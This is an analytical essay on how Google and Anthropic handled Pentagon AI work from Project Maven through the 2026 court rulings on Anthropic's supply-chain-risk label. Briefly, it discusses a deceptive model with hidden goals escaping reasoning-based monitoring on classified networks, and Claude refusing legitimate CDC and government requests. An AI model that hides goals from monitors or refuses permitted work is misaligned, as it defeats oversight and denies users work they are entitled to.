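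Six days later Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". The list also ruled out surveillance that violates international norms. Google said it would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

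The weapons clause, like the NeurIPS rule on lethality, depended on a technology's main purpose, so it might have allowed Maven itself. Google's reviewers seem to have read the clause narrowly, since in March 2019 they approved letting Maven's new contractor run some of the work on Google's cloud servers.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications that the contract required.

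### Who took over the work

Several companies replaced Google on Maven, although people often name only Palantir. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, the Google executive Kent Walker told employees that an unnamed technology company would take over the contract and that Google had worked closely with the Pentagon on the transition. As with MIT's missile guidance laboratory, Google's work continued after its refusal. Its algorithms stayed in use under another company until Apple bought that company in 2020, according to Lawfare's review of a book about Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson.

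Microsoft and Amazon also took on Maven work, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. AI News (2019) reported in December that Palantir had joined them. A Palantir prototype became the Maven Smart System, the software that now lets officers see and use what Maven's algorithms find.

There is no sign that Maven stopped or slowed when Google left. Google gave nine months' notice and kept working until the contract ran out, so the Pentagon had time to find replacements. Still, the Center for Public Integrity found from internal documents and interviews that the Pentagon was "reeling" from the loss and had no good plan for winning over Silicon Valley. Maven might have been in serious trouble if Microsoft and Amazon had followed Google, but they saw its exit as an opportunity.

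Google soon wanted more military work. In November 2019, Walker told a conference that the company was "eager to do more", according to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019). Google was already helping the Pentagon with cybersecurity and health care, and helping DARPA make AI more robust. It had refused one project connected to weapons while contributing to research that could make such projects safer.

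Maven, meanwhile, moved from surveillance to targeting. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in North Carolina in the summer of 2020, less than three years after Maven's first algorithms had begun helping analysts with drone video. An AI program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. After soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

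In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* puts the whole program at $13 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the contract's limit unless it includes other contracts or planned spending. Every branch of the American military now uses Maven's systems, according to W. W. Norton's summary of Manson's book *Project Maven*.

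### Whether Maven became less safe

Little information about Maven's accuracy is public. Press reports from 2024 say that in tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. *Point, click, destroy*, a magazine review of Manson's book, gives success rates of 70% in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, and mentions trouble with snow in Ukraine. Researchers would expect software trained mostly on pictures of deserts to be brittle in this way.

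The figures are hard to interpret. A success rate of 60% might mean the software missed four tanks in ten, or that four in ten of the things it identified as tanks were something else. Missing a tank could get soldiers killed, and mistaking a bus for a tank could kill everyone on board. The figures also don't show how many mistakes officers caught before anyone fired.

This evidence does not show that Google's absence made Maven less safe. Google's algorithms have no published error rate to compare with later ones, and by 2024 the military was using Maven for a much harder and more dangerous job. Google's software would probably have done badly in the snow too, given the same desert images from the Pentagon. In 2018 Google had some of the world's best image-recognition researchers, who might have fixed such problems sooner, but nobody can show that they would have.

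The clearest loss when Google left was public scrutiny. Google's employees and the journalists they talked to had revealed a hidden contract and started a public argument about what the military should do with AI. Palantir has worked for intelligence agencies since its early years, so its employees were much less likely to revolt. But Google's employees were objecting to the project's purpose, and most couldn't look for its technical faults. Pentagon officials supervised Maven before and after Google left.

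Google also probably would not have kept Maven small, because it had expected its revenue from the project to grow more than twentyfold and so had little reason to resist new uses. The speed at which the military uses Maven may now be a bigger danger than the error rate. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that adding language models, including Anthropic's Claude, raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds. She thinks the military is gradually losing the ability to cross-check them.

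### How long the promises lasted

The AI researchers' pledge on autonomous weapons came in July 2018, a month after Google's principles. Its signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using such weapons. DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, signed as an organization. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, signed as individuals. The pledge had no procedure for deciding whether a signer had broken it. It also left open whether selling a general-purpose model to an army that wants autonomous weapons counts as supporting them, the question that later mattered most.

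Google's competitors loosened their limits on military use before Google did. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, though it kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons. That December it agreed to work with Anduril, a company that makes autonomous weapons, on defenses against drones. In November 2024 Meta exempted American defense agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use of its Llama models. Meta could never enforce the ban well, because anyone can download Llama. Chinese researchers linked to the army had already adapted an older version for military intelligence.

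On February 4, 2025, Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The ban had lasted six years and eight months. Google's stated reason, quoted in The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Like the Japanese scientists' norm against defense grants, the ban weakened when demand for military research rose and other organizations were willing to do the work.

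Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, has since insisted that the principles haven't changed. This is partly true, because the 2018 version already said that Google would accept a risky project only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and the company still claims to weigh projects this way. But the new version dropped the list of things that Google would not do whatever the benefits. A company that only weighs benefits against risks can approve almost anything, and its employees can't know in advance what it will refuse.

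### The drone contest and the classified contract

Google did refuse at least one weapons project after it changed the principles. In early 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for directing swarms of autonomous drones by voice. A commander might say "left", and the software would turn the word into instructions for the drones. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but on February 11 the company told the government it was dropping out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records Bloomberg saw. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

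If Bloomberg is right, Google's review process could still stop a project without a written ban. The withdrawal probably had little effect on the drones, though. OpenAI, xAI and Palantir had also advanced, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, so the Pentagon had other teams to choose from. Because Google gave a different reason in public, its withdrawal also created little of the stigma that an open refusal might have.

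Google's other military work was growing quickly. It had won a share of a $9 billion cloud contract in 2022. In December 2025 the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini models for a new AI platform serving its roughly three million employees, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). In March 2026 Google added AI agents for unclassified work and was also discussing classified work.

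On April 27, 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified work. They argued that because classified networks have no connection to the public internet, Google can't see what users ask its models or what they do with the answers. They concluded that only a complete refusal could guarantee that Google's AI would not contribute to surveillance or autonomous weapons.

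Google signed the contract that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It allows use for any lawful government purpose and discourages a few uses, but doesn't give Google a veto. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted that these terms were reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's.

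This contract weakens the argument that careful companies should stay involved, because a supplier that can't see how the military uses its product will miss many faults and much misuse. Google can still test Gemini before delivering it, and its tests may be better than a less careful company's. After delivery, Google depends on what the Pentagon chooses to tell it.

### Alex Turner's attempt to win binding terms

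The most detailed account of what happened inside Google is Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. In January 2026, after federal officers killed two people in Minneapolis, Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to end Google's contracts with American immigration agencies. In February the Pentagon threatened Anthropic for refusing to allow two uses of its models, and Turner then tried to stop Google from accepting the terms Anthropic had rejected.

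He started with well-known scientists. At a conference in Paris that month, he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to make a statement supporting Anthropic. Russell agreed, and from the stage he called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". The conference's organizer, a group Russell had founded, promised to poll its members about a joint statement, but according to Turner, neither the poll nor the statement ever appeared. Yoshua Bengio declined to make a statement.

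Turner thought a hundred ordinary engineers could resign from Google without changing anything, but that Jeff Dean's resignation would make a difference. Dean was by then Google's chief scientist and a leader of Gemini. About 250 employees signed a petition asking him to resist the deal. In March, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, though Google itself did not. He had lunch with Turner on March 17.

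Turner took a 25-page proposal to the lunch. It would have ruled out mass profiling of people and targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defense. A seven-member body under the chief scientist would review contracts, and the cloud business, which sells them, would hold two of the seats. The body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but all AI employees would learn that he had from a yearly report. To abolish the body, Google would have to give notice and disclose any unfixed violations the body had found. Turner expected Google to bargain, so he included some less important demands that he was willing to drop.

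Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body, and Turner doesn't disclose what else they discussed. On April 1 Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy officials. They eventually passed him to members of their staff, who liked the proposal but told him an answer would take months. Google signed the contract less than four weeks after his message to Hassabis, and Turner left the company.

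Turner's account is one-sided, but it is specific about dates and frank about his failures. Its weakest point is his belief that Dean never threatened to resign, which he infers from the lack of binding limits in the contract. Dean could have fought hard in private and lost, especially since the Pentagon was demanding the same terms from every supplier. Turner himself thinks the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and used xAI's models instead. In that case, he wanted Google to walk away and hoped OpenAI and Anthropic might join it.

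Google explained its decision differently. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. She added that Google still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Hassabis argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. By Turner's account, Hassabis had come to prefer trust and a say in decisions to formal controls after Google refused to let DeepMind become partly independent.

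Turner answered that the people who stayed involved had not won a single binding limit. That is strong evidence, at least for this contract, against the premise that those who stay have influence. The drone contest is some evidence for the premise, because people inside Google apparently stopped that project. But that product was plainly for weapons and Google had little to lose by leaving, whereas the classified contract involved Google's main AI product and a customer that had just shown how it would punish a refusal.

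Turner also worries about accidents, specifically that a model with hidden goals would face the least monitoring where it could do the most damage. One of the best ways to catch an AI model deceiving its users is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's specialists can't do this on a classified network, and the military may lack people trained to do it. The Pentagon could solve much of this by training its own staff or giving outside specialists security clearances.

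### What officials remembered about 2018

Google's refusal in 2018 still affected its relations with the Pentagon eight years later. In March 2026, The New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up a contract after employees protested. The court brief that Dean and other employees signed added to their concern. Some in the Trump administration worried that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

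The memory of its exit from Project Maven did lasting harm to Google, and perhaps to anyone hoping to influence the Pentagon through it. An official who expects a supplier to leave will be slow to give it important work or listen to its advice. But the exit could also have given Google bargaining power, since its threat to leave was more believable than most. There is no sign that Google used this power. A company that wants to overcome a reputation for unreliability may even accept weaker terms to prove its loyalty, though nobody has shown that this explains the contract.

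### Why employees had less power in 2026

| | Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 600 at the signing and 1,000 a week later |
| Share of the workforce | Nearly 5% | About 0.5% |
| What Google supplied | Image-recognition software for one project | Access to a general-purpose model |
| Rivals | Several had wanted the contract | OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms |
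| Outcome | Google let the contract expire | Google signed |

The shares are based on estimates that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and 190,000 by 2026. These shares probably exaggerate the fall in opposition, because organizing had become harder. According to Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, Google had closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google also never clearly told its staff about the contract, and some had not heard of the letter. About a third of the letter's signers stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation.

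Employees had also lost most of their ability to withhold the work. Maven needed people to build and improve software for a particular task, so engineers could refuse to join the team. Google had already built Gemini for hundreds of millions of other users. Its engineers could have denied Gemini to the Pentagon only if they stopped improving the company's main AI product, which very few people who object to a military contract are ready to do.

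The government had also made refusal riskier for Google. When the company refused in 2018, it gave up a small contract and some goodwill. In 2026, the Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors, and Google was still defending itself against the government in antitrust cases. Pichai therefore had much stronger reasons to side with the Pentagon than with his employees.

Few people are known to have resigned over the contract. Turner knew of one other, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported Mayrhofer's departure in June. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). *Google chief scientist Jeff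 Dean leaves after 27 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reported that Dean left in August to start a company, but it isn't clear that the contract had anything to do with it.

Liguori had joined DeepMind to work on routing power through electrical grids, so her departure had little effect on the Pentagon. But it left Google with one fewer employee willing to object, as Turner's and Mayrhofer's departures had. This is a small example of the selection effect, although the three had not been able to change the contract while at Google.

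## Anthropic's refusal of two uses and its replacement at the Pentagon

Google gave up a military contract in 2018 and accepted one with almost no limits in 2026. Anthropic instead sold its Claude models to the Pentagon but barred two uses, and it kept barring them when the Pentagon demanded a contract without exceptions. This is the largest test so far of conditional supply. In theory, the strategy should satisfy both sides of the debate about refusal, because the supplier sets a limit and still stays involved enough to notice faults.

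### What Anthropic sold and what it barred

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Claude was the first leading AI model on classified government networks, which it reached through Palantir and Amazon. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

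*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of what Anthropic sold. It is a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the company's two lawsuits against the government. National security users had a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, with looser rules than those for other customers. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But the rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly the use of autonomous weapons.

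Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these rules. It could not see what military users asked Claude, or change or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov included a program that scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the program could not block anything. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, the company would have found out only if somebody told it.

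A company can also set limits by training a model to refuse certain requests, which works even on a network the company cannot see. But this method is clumsy, because the model has to recognize which requests are forbidden. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version. It presumably did so because questions about dangerous germs look similar whoever asks them. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

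### The demand for all lawful purposes

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a requirement for all of the department's AI contracts.

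Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. That objection could disappear if a later model passed demanding tests. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written with AI in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people that its analysts would never have time to combine. A model could combine them all, and a more reliable model would make this problem worse.

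Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft contract language by email from December to early March. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to provide what national defense needs, to take Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger, while the second implied that it was essential to national security.

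Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label and ordered military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The department completed the paperwork the following week. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

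The label is normally for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it at least half of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The disputed July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, so the government had threatened Anthropic with a loss many times larger than the contract.

### The case against a supplier's veto

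Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". This is the Pentagon's most important argument, and people who approve of Anthropic's two limits should take it seriously. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. Another supplier might forbid using its model to defend a country its owner dislikes. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, officers would need to know which list applied to each program they relied on.

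The Pentagon also feared that a model might fail during an operation. In a four-page memo on March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during fighting. He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

If a ship were attacked by more drones than its crew could shoot down one at a time, its officers might have to decide whether software that picks targets and fires back counts as lethal autonomous warfare, and then call Anthropic for permission. The Pentagon's directive exempts some defensive weapons on crewed ships from senior review, so Anthropic's contract could have been stricter than the government's rule in the kind of emergency where a delay would be most dangerous.

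Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive's question about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude.

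Anthropic had good answers to much of this. It had no way to switch off a delivered model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new version before approving it. The company was not trying to stop the military from building autonomous weapons with someone else's software. "All lawful purposes" is also a weak limit on those weapons, because the directive does not forbid any particular weapon and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

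The Pentagon's arguments are therefore reasonable grounds for buying from someone else, but much less convincing grounds for calling Anthropic a security threat. The department could have let the agreement lapse, but as the legal blog Notice & Comment observed, it did not end the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

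| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
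| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, but it still argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech. This conclusion rested partly on Michael's memo, which complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also kept discussing how agencies might use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, to defend computer systems. Lin thought that officials who truly feared sabotage would not do this.

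The ruling struck down the first label, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, so the ruling did not give Anthropic a right to its contract.

The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the second label while it considered the case. It was reluctant to interfere in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the label, holding that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, because its definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

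Katsas was not persuaded by Anthropic's lack of a kill switch, since the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the military cannot keep using an old version forever. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had also stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail.

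Both courts were right on the technical question of control. Anthropic can't change the version of Claude the military already has, but it decides how the next one will behave. The Pentagon can test the next version and reject it, but it would then have to keep using an older model. Every company that trains models for the military has this kind of influence, including those that accept all lawful uses.

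Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because it lists manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious addition of unwanted functions. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

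Henderson's warning matters for safety because a supplier that believes its model is not ready for some use now takes a legal risk by writing that belief into a contract. It can still warn the Pentagon informally, but officials can ignore a warning much more easily than a contract. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

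The government's lawyers described the first label much more narrowly than Hegseth had. They told Lin's court that it would not stop a military contractor from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool to write software for a military system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with the company.

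### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

A week later, 17 former national security officials, including former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They called the Pentagon's stated reasons a pretext because it had announced the punishment on social media before preparing a justification. They also pointed out that no other court can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so the ruling applies to every defense contractor in the country. Anthropic's earlier supporters in the case included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties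 groups and a group of Catholic theologians.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, gives the court reasons to reconsider, arguing that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points and that Congress's own statements suggest it was worried about different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the president's side in three major cases since 2018. That is a small number of cases to predict from. The court does not appear to have announced a decision by early December, so the second label remains in force.

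### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

On September 10, 195 days after Hegseth announced the label, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers and that the rest would move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had narrowly missed the 180-day deadline it set in early March for removing Anthropic's products.

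Michael said that the work on Maven, Palantir's targeting software, had moved "months ago" and that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were the replacements, but the BBC reported that Claude was still in use there. The disagreement matters because Maven helps choose targets and has more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Outsiders can't check either account, and Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, had an interest in making the replacement look easy.

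Even so, this is the clearest case of displacement in the debate about military AI. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", but OpenAI, Google and xAI had already built comparable models for civilian customers. The Pentagon needed only to approve them, install them and connect them to its software, which took months instead of years.

The military also didn't have to manage without Claude in the meantime, because Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. Anthropic's refusal therefore caused almost no delay, and it wasn't meant to cause any. Abruptly withdrawing the model during a war could have caused more disruption, but it might also have endangered soldiers and civilians and confirmed the Pentagon's worst fears about suppliers.

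No public evidence shows whether Maven makes more mistakes with the new models. Michael said that users liked recent versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Neither preference nor speed measures accuracy, and a faster model may encourage officers to approve more targets in less time.

Michael was probably right that depending on one model was a mistake. With several models, the military can switch if one turns out to have a serious fault. Officers can also compare the models' answers, although models trained on similar data may make the same errors. But having several suppliers makes each one easier to replace, so each will have less influence when it objects to something.

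### What Anthropic's rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was an angry competitor, so his remark isn't good evidence about the contract, but it raises the important question of what a company can enforce.

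The terms are hard to compare because the public sources for them differ greatly in quality. Anthropic's terms appear in a court's findings of undisputed fact, while those of the other three are known mostly from company statements and press reports.

| | Barred uses | Control of safety settings | Right to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Lethal autonomous warfare; mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic trained the model; the Pentagon tested it before use | By contract only, with no view of how the military used Claude |
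| OpenAI | Says it has the same two red lines | Says it keeps "full discretion" | Unclear |
| Google | Reportedly discourages a few uses but permits any lawful one | Reportedly adjusts them when the government asks | Reportedly no veto |
| xAI | Reportedly accepted all lawful uses | Unclear | Unclear |

Google and OpenAI say they oppose the uses that Anthropic barred, but critics told Axios that these commitments rest on contract language that isn't legally binding. Phrases such as Google's "appropriate human oversight" also leave the Pentagon a lot of room to decide what is appropriate.

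Control of the safety settings could matter more than the list of barred uses. A filter or a trained refusal works even on a classified network, unless the company has agreed to change it when the government asks, as Google reportedly has. If OpenAI really keeps full discretion over these settings, that may be a more useful protection than Anthropic's two prohibitions were.

However, that discretion may matter little. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, notes that under the White House's June 2026 memorandum, a supplier needs the government's approval even to modify a model that troops depend on. OpenAI could still decide how to train its next model, but the September ruling suggests it could receive the same label as Anthropic if it used that power to block something the Pentagon wanted.

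### What Anthropic's presence had achieved

Anthropic's two limits were in force for about two years. During that time, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance and, outside the dispute over the limits, only positive feedback. Nobody has shown that the limits changed anything the military did. The Pentagon may not have wanted to use Claude for either purpose at that time, and Anthropic could not have known if it had.

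Anthropic did give the Pentagon expert advice. In an email on January 15, Amodei explained in detail why the company wanted its limits, and said they came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. People who oppose refusal hope for this kind of help, in which a supplier tells a customer what its product cannot safely do. The Pentagon refused to put the advice in a contract, though its engineers may still have learned something from it.

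Claude's refusals of individual tasks are a more direct effect, but it is hard to say whether they made anyone safer. The best-documented example comes from the CDC, and Anthropic treated those refusals as a problem to fix. Blocking a legitimate task can also do harm, such as when an analyst can't get a warning translated in time. Neither side has published a list of the blocked requests, which would show how many were dangerous and how many were false alarms.

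Anthropic's question about the Venezuelan operation was a modest attempt at scrutiny. A supplier would normally want to know how its product performed in an important operation, and a company with cleared staff is well placed to ask. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Michael cited the question as evidence that Anthropic was a threat, and other suppliers will be more careful about asking such questions as a result.

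### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth announced the label. American forces were still using Claude. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. In November 2026, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, overreliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26.

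Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a person makes the final decision about a strike, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. Claude may not have been the only model involved in the war. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reported a senior Pentagon official's claim that the military had used Grok in strikes on Iran. In November, Iran accused the United States of using both Maven and Claude in the war and demanded accountability, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026).

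The reported causes call for different remedies. If an old record wrongly described the building as a military target, any company's model could have repeated the mistake, and the records needed updating. If officers relied too much on the software, they needed more time or better training. If they ignored a warning, someone or something had already caught the error, and commanders failed to respond properly. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed or whether a different model would have changed the outcome.

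Neither of Anthropic's limits would have applied to the Minab strike if a person approved it. The company had barred weapons that act without human control but accepted the use of Claude in a system that helps people choose targets very quickly. Accepting that use mattered more than the ban for most of what armies do with AI today. A condition on how carefully officers must check each target would have been more relevant to Minab than a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

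Such a condition has to be demanding to have any effect. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has asked Congress for a "five-second rule" to give people time to think before an AI weapon acts. Five seconds is far too short to find out whether a building has become a school. Maven can also reportedly process one target every 17 seconds, so a single officer could spend five seconds on each target without slowing the system down.

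Amodei's admission that he did not know Claude's role is also worrying because a company can't fix faults it isn't told about, even if it stays involved. When an airliner crashes, its manufacturer usually helps investigators find the cause and then corrects the design if necessary. Anthropic had a top secret clearance, so secrecy alone did not have to prevent something similar here, but its contract apparently gave it no right to learn about accidents.

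### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal has not yet produced a law that limits military AI. In April, Axios described Congress as far from passing one, although advocates said interest was growing. Senator Kelly's provision on human responsibility for lethal force has since gone into the annual defense bill, but the dispute was only one of many reasons for it. The White House moved in the opposite direction with its June memorandum. In Europe, a company in Anthropic's position would have to rely on its contract alone, because the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems exclusively for military use.

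The lawsuits could still change this. If the full appeals court adopts Henderson's view, suppliers will be able to refuse particular uses openly without being treated as security risks under the 2018 law. That would protect every later company that wants to set conditions, and might be the most valuable result of the dispute. If the September ruling stands, Anthropic will have helped set a precedent against suppliers setting conditions.

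The refusal mostly affected what Anthropic's rivals said. Anthropic's public stand probably made it embarrassing for OpenAI and Google to accept military work without also opposing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But Google signed its contract two months after Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, on terms reportedly weaker than OpenAI's. If the refusal had set a standard for the industry, Google's contract should have been at least as strict as OpenAI's.

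The military's use of AI did not visibly slow or narrow, but the Pentagon changed how it buys AI. It learned not to depend on one company, and its suppliers saw what they might lose by refusing openly. As a result, the next company to set conditions is less likely to succeed on its own.

The outcome might have been different if OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same two limits in February. The Pentagon would then have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force several companies at once. But Anthropic's competitors would have had to give up a large opportunity, and perhaps to coordinate in a way that raised antitrust concerns. The Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives would also have been much more serious, because four companies would have been setting policy together.

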